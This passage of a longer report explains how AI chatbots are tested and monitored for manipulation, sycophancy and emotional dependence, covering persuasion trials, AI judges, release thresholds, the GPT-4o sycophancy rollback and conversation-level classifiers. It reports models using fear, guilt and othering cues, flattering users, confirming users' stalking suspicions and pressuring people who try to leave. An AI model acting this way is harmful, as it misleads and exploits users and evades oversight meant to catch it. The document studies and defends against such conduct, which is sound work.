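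Researchers can produce conversations of that length by simulating users. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play users with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice. When told to manipulate, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to real people. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. Simulations are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often customers will encounter a tactic.

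Red teamers can follow up a suspicious reply in ways that a script can't. But a company can dismiss their impressions more easily than a score, as OpenAI did when its testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Some outside testing resembles a large refusal test. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside evaluators ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. A search for overt harm would miss most of the tactics in Tom's conversation.

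Gausen argues that only randomised trials can establish a model's effect on people, because influence depends on who the user is, what they already believe and how long they talk. The four methods work best in sequence. Refusal tests and simulations can be run on every version, red teamers can look for what those tests missed, and a trial can then test the version the company plans to release.

### Choosing the participants and the baseline

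Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one for each domain in each of the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants in total. They randomly assigned about a third of the people in each domain to each condition:

1. In the explicit-steering condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative cues.
2. In the non-explicit condition, they gave it the same kind of goal without asking for manipulation, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
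3. In the control condition, people read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to an AI.

People in the first two conditions exchanged at least five messages with the model. The non-explicit condition resembles dealing with a bank that wants to sell accounts, while the explicit one resembles dealing with a fraudster.

The baseline determines what a trial measures. Comparing the AI with one-sided cards shows whether it persuades better than a leaflet, while a baseline chat on a neutral subject shows the full effect of a persuasive conversation. A baseline conversation with the company's previous model shows whether the new release is more persuasive. None of these comparisons separates manipulation from honest argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". To isolate manipulation, a tester needs to compare the AI with a version that argues for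 the same goal using only reasons and evidence.

### Two worked examples

Suppose 100 people talk to the bank's chatbot and 100 read a leaflet, and then everyone can sign a petition. In the chatbot group 40 sign, so the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. In the leaflet group 30 sign, so the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.43, or 1.56. The chatbot raised the signing rate by 10 percentage points, or by a third. If 5% of the leaflet group had signed, the same odds ratio would mean a rise from 5% to 7.6%, so testers should always publish the percentages along with the odds ratio.

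With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.87 to 2.79, so the chatbot might have had no effect or nearly tripled the odds. The trial would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%.

The second example concerns an average shift in opinion. Each group needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ shift)² people. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 and the tester wants to detect a shift of 2.5 points, the trial needs about 1,570 people per group. Detecting a shift half as large would take four times as many.

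Two groups of 1,570 would cost about $7,500, excluding staff time, at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific. A large AI company can afford that for every release, but testing each additional domain and country would cost the same again.

### What the Gemini 3 Pro study found

The table gives the share of people whose beliefs changed in the direction of the AI or the cards, with odds ratios relative to the cards in brackets.

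| Domain and measure | Cards | AI given only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy, belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance, belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance, belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health, belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
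| Health, belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

Judged by odds ratios, the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Much of that difference comes from how well the cards worked. When told to manipulate, the AI strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but the health cards worked nearly as well as the AI, while the finance cards worked very poorly. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards' presentation may have mattered. The health cards looked like focus-group reviews, with lines about falling asleep in 15 minutes, while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions.

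In the health study, however, people who talked to the AI that had only a goal were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards. They also found the AI repetitive, and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the policy study. The researchers think the model's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The difference in strengthened beliefs was only just statistically significant. It also doesn't show that the model is safe for health advice, because the AI told to manipulate flipped more beliefs than the cards did.

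Actions changed less than beliefs. In the policy study, 34% of card readers signed the petition, compared with 39% and 40% in the two AI groups. In the finance study, 52% of card readers staked their extra bonus, compared with 60% and 62% in the AI groups. The AI had no detectable effect on donations, requests for a financial adviser or either health action. A company would therefore have overestimated its model's influence on behaviour if it had measured only beliefs, and detected none if it had measured only donations.

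Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 comparisons listed in the appendix (the main text gives 9 of 14). People in India were more willing to sign petitions and spend their bonus in the policy and health studies, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

The researchers pooled the conditions within each country, so the differences between countries may come from how readily people there sign or spend in general. The policies also differed, with farm subsidies in India and tax on private school fees in the UK. The results are a good reason to repeat a trial wherever the model will be used, but they don't show that the AI's advantage over the cards is greater in one country than in another.

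### Checking the AI judge

Akbulut and colleagues used an AI judge to search for the eight cues because reading every reply would have taken people too long. In the policy study, it found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when the model was given only a goal. The second figure is more worrying for ordinary businesses because the instructions in that case didn't ask for manipulation and explicitly ruled out deception. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt.

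These percentages depend on how accurate the judge is. The researchers first tested it on clear examples that two to five outside experts had labelled. It agreed with the experts 94.8% of the time. Of the replies it flagged, 92.8% contained the cue, and it found 93.8% of the cues that were present.

They then tested the judge on up to 100 difficult replies for each cue, comparing its labels with those of two people. Accuracy fell to 57.3%. The replies all came from conversations in which an earlier version of the judge had flagged the cue, so the test reveals little about subtle manipulation that the judge overlooks. In a smaller exercise, agreement between experts and the judge was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers take this as a good sign because experts and laypeople agreed even less, at −0.046, but that score also means that people don't reliably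 agree on these cases.

A judge's errors distort the measured rate most when manipulation is rare. If 50 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, a judge that catches 94% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 47 replies correctly and about 48 wrongly. The tester would report a rate of 9.5% when the true rate was 5%. The Gemini judge probably makes fewer false flags than this on ordinary advice, because it flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model was helping someone decide. Forceful but honest arguments are harder to classify, and a model with a goal produces more of them.

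A developer who adopts a judge like this should have people label a random sample of replies from the actual test, including some that the judge did not flag. The developer also has to validate the judge in each domain where it will be used. Akbulut and colleagues validated theirs only on policy conversations, so they published no cue rates for finance or health.

### Why more manipulation did not reliably mean more influence

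In the policy study, telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues (propensity), yet the two AI groups did not differ significantly on any measure of belief or action (efficacy). A tester who relied on propensity alone would have ranked the version told to manipulate as far more dangerous, a difference the efficacy results did not support.

The most likely explanation is that ordinary argument produced most of the persuasion. Both versions could make a case for the policy and answer objections, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they offered facts. Some tactics may also backfire. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs, while those in which it used othering or cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more likely to change them. These are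 only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

Explicit steering produced significantly more change in three of the twelve comparisons, one in finance and two in health, so the study doesn't show that manipulation is harmless. In health, explicit steering raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%. Finance and health are the two domains without cue rates, so the study can't show which tactics, if any, were responsible. A good result on propensity or efficacy therefore doesn't make up for a bad result on the other.

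### Google's threshold

A test protects people only if some result would change the company's plans. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google would add harmful manipulation to the severe risks it assesses before release. Google sets a "critical capability level" for each such risk, the point at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions.

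Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the level for manipulation as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must come from people's interactions with the model and be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and expects to revise it.

Each critical level has a lower alert threshold, meant to warn Google before a model reaches that level. A model that sets off the alert gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If it reaches the critical level, Google must add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before outside release. Google also recommends protecting such a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, against theft by insiders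 and well-resourced criminals. It doesn't recommend the costlier protection it wants for models that speed up AI research, because manipulation does damage more slowly and society has other defenses.

Google applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, using a trial with 610 people. Google DeepMind reports that the new model used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when just asked to help. Its effect on people was not significantly greater, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. Google based its decision mainly on how much the model influenced people, so the rise in manipulative cues led only to further monitoring and research.

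The trial was too small to show that the two models were equally persuasive. Even if 421 people had talked to each model and answers had a standard deviation of 25, a difference would have had to be at least 4.8 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial of this size would probably miss the 3.5-point gap that Hackenburg and colleagues found between two versions of GPT-4o.

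Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold. Google did not state the threshold. In the larger study of Gemini 3 Pro, the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs in finance was 4.76, so the maximum a company reports depends on which domains and countries it includes. Outsiders can't check a company's decision without knowing both the threshold and which tests count towards it.

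A better rule would use the whole confidence interval. Suppose a company sets its alert at an odds ratio of 2. The invented petition trial's estimate of 1.56 is below that, but its interval reached 2.79. The company should then recruit more people or treat the alert as triggered. Otherwise, the easiest way to pass would be to run a small, cheap trial.

The framework may also miss changes between major releases. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, but reassesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It judges this partly from general benchmarks, which might not detect a change in post-training that made the model more persuasive. Running a small set of simulated conversations on every update would help catch such changes.

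### OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, published in December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations, and its Model Spec.

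Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits these criteria badly because its effects build up slowly, people can change their minds back, and propaganda existed long before AI. The revision left OpenAI without a persuasion threshold that could delay a model's release, although its usage rules still applied after release.

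Google has kept its threshold for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on harmful manipulation that covers threat models, an assessment against the critical level and independent outside testing. xAI also assesses harmful manipulation under its own risk framework, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

### Is a threshold worth having?

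The main argument for a threshold is that it forces a company to run the tests. Without the new risk category, Google would have had less reason to pay for human trials, and outsiders might not have learned that Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative cues than its predecessor. Usage rules can't replace such tests, because they limit how customers may use the model without revealing what it can do. A threshold set in advance also makes it harder for a company to lower its standards when a launch is close.

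Critics can fairly object that nobody knows which score would indicate a dangerous model. The harm Google describes would be severe and widespread, while a trial measures small choices by paid volunteers. King (2026) accepts in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Velez and colleagues' field experiment supports this caution, since it found that hidden persuasion had a very small effect. A threshold based on laboratory odds ratios could therefore delay the release of a harmless model. It could also allow the release of a harmful one, because the trials so far have covered only text conversations with individuals. King reports that Google plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next.

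Google's threshold also covers only misuse, in which someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate other people. A chatbot that flatters users because of its training, or pleads with them to stay because that raises engagement, would probably never reach it. The framework lets Google consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected, so Google could treat manipulation as less of a reason to hold a model back if it becomes common across the industry.

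On balance, the threshold is worth keeping, mostly because it requires testing, but the scale of harm it describes is too extreme for it to be the only trigger. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for some other risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, to address significant harms before they became severe, but it set none for manipulation. A lower level could require a company to investigate whenever a new model uses manipulative cues more often than the last one, as Gemini 3 Pro did. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets its own evaluation duties, but it also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Companies therefore currently have little outside pressure to act when a model tends to manipulate but hasn't been shown to cause harm.

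## Monitoring conversations after release

Once the public is using a chatbot, its developer no longer has to guess how people will talk to it. The company holds the conversations, knows which version of the model wrote each reply, and can see who comes back the next day. It usually can't see what people wanted from a conversation, what they believed afterwards, or whom they might have talked to instead. A monitoring programme has to work around those gaps. At Tom's bank, it might run like this:

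1. The team chooses signals, such as how often the chatbot pressures a customer who says goodbye, and writes down what level would trigger an investigation.
2. It samples conversations at random, and takes a separate sample from the heaviest users.
3. A language model labels the sampled conversations, and people check some of the labels.
4. The team follows the same customers for months to see whether a pattern is growing.
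5. If a signal moves, the team withholds the suspected feature from a random group of customers to find out whether the feature is the cause.
6. The bank changes or withdraws whatever caused the problem, and the team measures again.

The random sample in step 2 shows how common a problem is, but it may contain very few of the people most affected. The sample of heavy users is there to find those people, but its results don't describe the average customer.

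### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | Whether a product change made people stay longer | Whether they wanted to stay |
| Return visits | Whether use is becoming a habit | Whether the habit does them good |
| Replies to a goodbye | Whether the chatbot tries to keep people who have said they are leaving | Anything about people who leave without a word |
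| Agreement rate | How often the chatbot endorses what users say | Whether the users were right |
| Reliance | Whether people hand over decisions or say they can't cope without the chatbot | Whether they had anywhere better to turn |
| Displaced contact with people | Only what users happen to mention | How much time they spend with others |

Session length and return visits are the hardest measures to interpret. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking models, some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, so return visits can rise while enjoyment falls.

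The agreement rate becomes useful when the monitor knows what the answer should have been. One way to arrange this is to give the chatbot both sides of the same dispute. If it tells both the landlord and the tenant that they are entirely in the right, it is flattering at least one of them. Chat records can't show whether AI use is replacing time with other people, so measuring that requires a survey or an experiment. The trial that paid people to give up AI assistants found that they met others more often.

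### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

Before releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI tested it with a small number of them and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. These signals measure whether people like or use a model, and people tend to like a model that agrees with them. The test could have exposed the problem if someone had also scored the replies for sycophancy.

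The warnings came from expert testers, who were mostly uneasy about the model's tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Company researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring (a model's habit of echoing the user), but their work was not yet part of the launch process. When managers had to choose, they relied on the model's good metrics rather than the testers' vague unease.

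OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, which was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. Its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even in a few days the update could reach a large number of people.

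OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. It also promised sycophancy tests before release, an optional early-access phase for some updates, and public notes on the known limitations of both small and big updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Outsiders can't easily check most of these promises about process. OpenAI described a more concrete change in October 2025, when it said it was adding emotional reliance to the standard tests for future models.

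### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a company has a million conversations, of which 0.1% are manipulative. Its classifier catches 90% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 of the 1,000 manipulative conversations and 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, about 8%, are manipulative.

The 90% is the classifier's recall and the 8% is its precision. A company can raise precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, but it will then miss more of the less obvious ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

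A second review of the flagged conversations helps, but it helps less if the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first. The table assumes that the second review keeps 90% of the correct flags.

| Share of false alarms the second stage lets through | Correct flags left | False alarms left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 30% | 810 | 2,997 | 21% |
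| 10% | 810 | 999 | 45% |
| 1% | 810 | 100 | 89% |

The last row is optimistic because a second model with similar instructions will probably repeat many of the first model's false alarms, such as flagging a forceful but honest argument for paying off a debt. A person might do better, but reading all 10,890 conversations at three minutes each would take almost 14 working weeks. The second stage also misses 90 manipulative conversations that the first stage caught, which raises the total missed from 100 to 190.

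The manipulative conversations that the first stage misses are hard to study. About one in 9,900 unflagged conversations is manipulative, so a reviewer who read a random thousand of them would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding any.

A company that reported its raw flags would also put the rate of manipulation at 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. It can correct for this by subtracting the false-flag rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. Here that gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But if the false-flag rate was really 0.9%, just a tenth of a percentage point lower, the result would be 0.21%, about twice as high.

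### Anthropic's review of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 in two stages. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

A small model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as routine technical work, leaving 110,233 (7.4%). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on the three kinds of distortion and on four circumstances that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, attachment, reliance, and treating the AI as an authority. It also described the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised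 each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's messages.

In one group of conversations, users believed that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, it called users' partners toxic or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Anthropic stresses in its summary that users usually asked for these judgments and messages and rarely pushed back. A monitor who searched only for a chatbot pushing its own agenda would have missed most of these cases.

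The researchers also looked for signs that the conversations had led to harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in 0.018% they seemed to have taken an action at odds with their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot.

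Sharma and colleagues tested both stages. On a separate set of 5,000 conversations, the small model filtered out 11.7% of those that the full classifier rated as moderate or severe for distortion. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as a human labeller 74% of the time, and came within one level 96% of the time. But that check covered only 50 conversations, and the researchers deliberately included many severe ones, so it provides little evidence of how often Opus would rate an ordinary conversation as severe.

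Opus gave the most common severe rating, for distorted beliefs, to about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of all conversations. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1% of the conversations it read, about 1,100 of those ratings would be false alarms. The true figure could therefore be well below the published one, and Sharma and colleagues don't present their rates as precise.

The researchers wanted to find users who treated Claude as a master or guru, but when they grouped the descriptions, the second-largest category was users who made Claude call *them* "Master". This mistake was not visible in the ratings.

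### How common the patterns are

| What the company counted | Conversations | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: severe potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | – | – |
| Claude: severe potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | – | – |
| Claude: severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 | – | – |
| Claude: severe attachment | 1 in 1,200 | – | – |
| Claude: severe reliance | 1 in 2,500 | – | – |
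| ChatGPT: possible heightened emotional attachment | – | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| ChatGPT: possible signs of psychosis or mania | – | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| ChatGPT: signs of suicidal thinking or planning | – | 0.15% | 0.05% |

The Claude figures describe conversations that could harm someone's judgement, and the ChatGPT figures describe the user's state, whatever the chatbot did, so none of them measures how often chatbots manipulate people. The figures also use different units. If someone sends 50 messages in a week and one shows attachment, that person counts fully in the weekly-user rate, but only 2% of their messages count in the message rate. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

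Small rates still involve many people. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's 0.15% would mean 1.2 million people showing signs of emotional dependence each week. Averages also hide differences between topics. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Reviewers with limited time should spend most of it on conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

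Companies use the same classifiers to judge whether a fix has worked. After an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users had fallen by about 80% in live traffic. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, OpenAI reported in an addendum to the model's system card, the pass rate rose from 50.7% to 97.6%, which means failures fell by 95%. For mental-health conversations, undesirable replies fell by an estimated 65% in live traffic and by 90% on the test. Improvement on a test can therefore overstate improvement in use. The live estimates are also imperfect because they depend on the company's definition of a good reply, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

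Newer models are getting similar checks. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use, including some where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable, and the same caution applies to logs.

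### Influence that builds up slowly

Suppose the bank's chatbot tells Tom in March that many savers his age are reviewing their accounts. In April it mentions that prices are rising, and in May it agrees that he has always been too cautious. A classifier that checks one message at a time would pass all three, because each is reasonable on its own and the pressure on Tom comes from the sequence.

Sharma and colleagues found such sequences within single conversations. When Claude's replies risked distorting a user's beliefs, the problem usually escalated as the user offered a suspicion, Claude endorsed it, and the user built a larger claim on the endorsement. Requests for moral verdicts or scripts more often stayed at the same level.

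Flagging a whole conversation because one message looks bad would make long conversations look dangerous merely because they are long. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a harmless conversation of ten messages has a 10% chance of at least one false flag, while one of 100 messages has a 63% chance. Sharma and colleagues told their classifier to consider how frequent the lapses were. One lapse every five to ten messages counted as a clear problem, while fewer than one in twenty generally didn't count as a pattern unless the stakes were high.

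A classifier that reads whole conversations still can't connect a user's messages from March with those from May if they are in separate chats. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which a model writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier warning signs. The system keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern arises. In OpenAI's tests of risks spread across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The system covers only those subjects, so months of steady persuasion or growing dependence would not trigger it.

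### What logs and a trial found about emotional use

The alternative is to follow the same people, as Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They ran 25 classifiers over more than three million conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for themes such as loneliness and dependence. The narrower ones checked for details such as pet names, and ran only if a relevant broad classifier had detected something.

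To find the people most likely to be affected, the researchers selected everyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on any day, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users. They studied about 6,000 of the heavy users, who spoke mostly English, over three months. On most measures, the majority of these users almost never showed emotional cues, while a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. A platform-wide average would have hidden that small group.

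For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line through the results. Most lines were flat or falling, but a minority rose, indicating growing emotional use. The logs don't show why it grew, since a bereavement and a chatbot that encourages attachment might produce the same line.

The project therefore included a four-week trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

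The trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, found no clear sign that voice makes people more emotional, and ChatGPT itself produced more emotional cues in text than in either voice. In the logs of ordinary use, however, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A company that relied on its logs alone might have blamed voice and restricted it to no effect.

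Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. They also reported more compulsive use and less contact with other people. The researchers didn't assign the amount of time, so these results can't show that longer use caused the harm. People with less social contact at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more, so low social contact may explain some of the link. The link was also modest, with a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and change in social contact, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation.

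The evidence that the design affected time spent with the chatbot is stronger, because the researchers assigned participants to each design. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, though speaking may take longer than typing. On average, participants became less lonely over the month and also socialised less. Fang and colleagues can't attribute either change to the chatbot, because the trial had no group without one and the season could have contributed.

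### Holding back a feature

A company can run a similar experiment on its own product by withholding a new feature from a random group of users, known as a holdout. If it gives a memory feature to 95% of users but not the other 5%, the two groups should differ only because of the feature. The company has to compare everyone who was offered memory with everyone who wasn't, because comparing people who switched it on with people who left it off would repeat the problem with voice.

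The holdout also needs to run long enough to detect effects that build slowly. If the trial of relationship-seeking models had lasted only two weeks, it would have shown the early appeal of the warmer versions but missed much of the attachment that developed later.

Detecting a change in a rare outcome requires large groups. Suppose 0.15% of users without the memory feature show heightened attachment, and the company wants to know whether the feature raises that to 0.18%. With perfect labels, it would need about 287,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a classifier that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of other users, it would need about 2.5 million per group. The false alarms don't favour either group, because they are about equally common in both, but their random variation makes the difference harder to detect. ChatGPT has enough users for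 this test, but a small companion app doesn't and should instead measure something more common, such as how long people stay after saying goodbye.

Phang and colleagues believe that platform users should be told about experiments on their emotional wellbeing and choose whether to take part. Their view is a strong argument against secretly giving people a feature that the company suspects is harmful. It is a weaker argument against delaying a feature for some users and comparing ordinary usage records. Surveys about loneliness or dependence would still need consent. People who agree to answer them may differ from those who don't, so the company should ask users with and without the feature in the same way.

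### Acting on a flag

How a company responds should depend on how often its flags are right. At 8% precision, contacting a flagged user's family would be a mistake more than nine times out of ten, but a reminder to take a break does little harm if the flag is wrong. OpenAI sends parents safety notifications about their teenagers' use of ChatGPT, and these need far better evidence than a break reminder.

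Flags that are too unreliable to act on individually can still reveal a faulty product. If the share of flagged conversations doubles on the day of an update, while the mix of users and the classifier stay the same, the company should suspect the update even though most individual flags are wrong. It can then change the system prompt within hours and replace the model afterwards, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

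### Privacy against detection

People tell chatbots about abuse, illness and suicidal thoughts, and a company checking for dependence has to search those conversations. Both companies limited what their researchers could see. For ordinary users, Phang and colleagues stored only the classifiers' labels, linked to internal user numbers. Anthropic's tool, now called Anthropic Insights, shows only categories and the share of conversations in each.

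Anthropic reports that this protection makes the tool's mistakes hard to catch, because nobody can read the underlying conversations. It also reports that the tool's results are sensitive to how a researcher words a question. Outside researchers whom Anthropic let use the tool first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

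Conversations that users submit with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are another source of readable text, but they aren't typical either. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the screening model kept about 22% of a sample of rated conversations and 7% of ordinary ones. A classifier that performs well on rated conversations may do worse on the rest.

Short retention periods also protect people, but they limit what a company can learn about changes over time. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations long enough to study a whole year, so Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated. They found that moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't tell whether the model, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

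A reasonable compromise is for the company to label all users' conversations automatically, delete the text on schedule, and pay a smaller group of users to let people read their conversations and to answer surveys for several months. The company could use those conversations to check its classifier and the surveys to record what happened after the chats ended. The group would probably under-represent people with the most to hide, so it can't replace the automated labels.

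### When the harmful signal is also the growth measure

The company that monitors conversations usually profits when users stay longer and return more often. The Decoder describes OpenAI as balancing safety against intense pressure to grow and turn users into paying customers. This conflict of interest exists even when everyone acts in good faith. If a new feature makes people stay 5% longer, the product team will count it as a success, and nobody has an obvious reason to check whether those people were trying to leave.

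Approval ratings don't correct this. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average, so the most misled users may be among the most satisfied.

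Training may not correct it either. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts designed to invite bad replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

The companies published these findings about their own products, and some are unflattering. But each company chose what to measure, how to define it and when to report it. A company can reduce this conflict of interest by pairing every growth measure with one that could show that growth is harming users. Session length could be paired with the minutes people spend in a chat after saying goodbye, and thumbs-up ratings with a survey a month later asking whether the advice turned out well. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on growth should decide what to do when one measure improves and the other worsens.

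## Monitoring proposed in governance papers and required by law

Several proposals published since 2024 would involve governments, independent testers or researchers in monitoring that companies now mostly do themselves. The proposals differ most in the consequences of a bad result, which could range from a poor public rating to a lawsuit on behalf of thousands of users. EU and US law already require some monitoring, but the most detailed duties apply to large online platforms and the largest AI models, so they may not cover a small companion app.

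### Public ratings for AI companions

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a discussion paper from the European Policy Centre, proposes a programme for AI companions similar to the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP). It would also cover general chatbots that people use for emotional support. In the mid-1990s, EU law required only a basic frontal crash test for new cars, and buyers could hardly compare the safety of different models. Euro NCAP began running tougher tests in 1997 and published the results as star ratings. When the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it.

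The programme's testers would check how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis, whether it flatters people, whether it makes them feel guilty for leaving, and whether its safeguards weaken during a long session. They would use the same commercial access as any other customer, and the law would forbid companies from obstructing them. The EU's AI Office could run the programme, but it already lacks resources, so Goutbeek also suggests an independent non-profit or a group of member states. A company with a bad score would have to show it to consumers, much as fridges carry energy labels. Regulators could also use the findings as evidence.

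Some of these tests would be easy to run. Repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test of 200 scripted goodbyes in all 24 official EU languages would take 4,800 short conversations per app. Testing what happens after months of personal conversation would be much harder.

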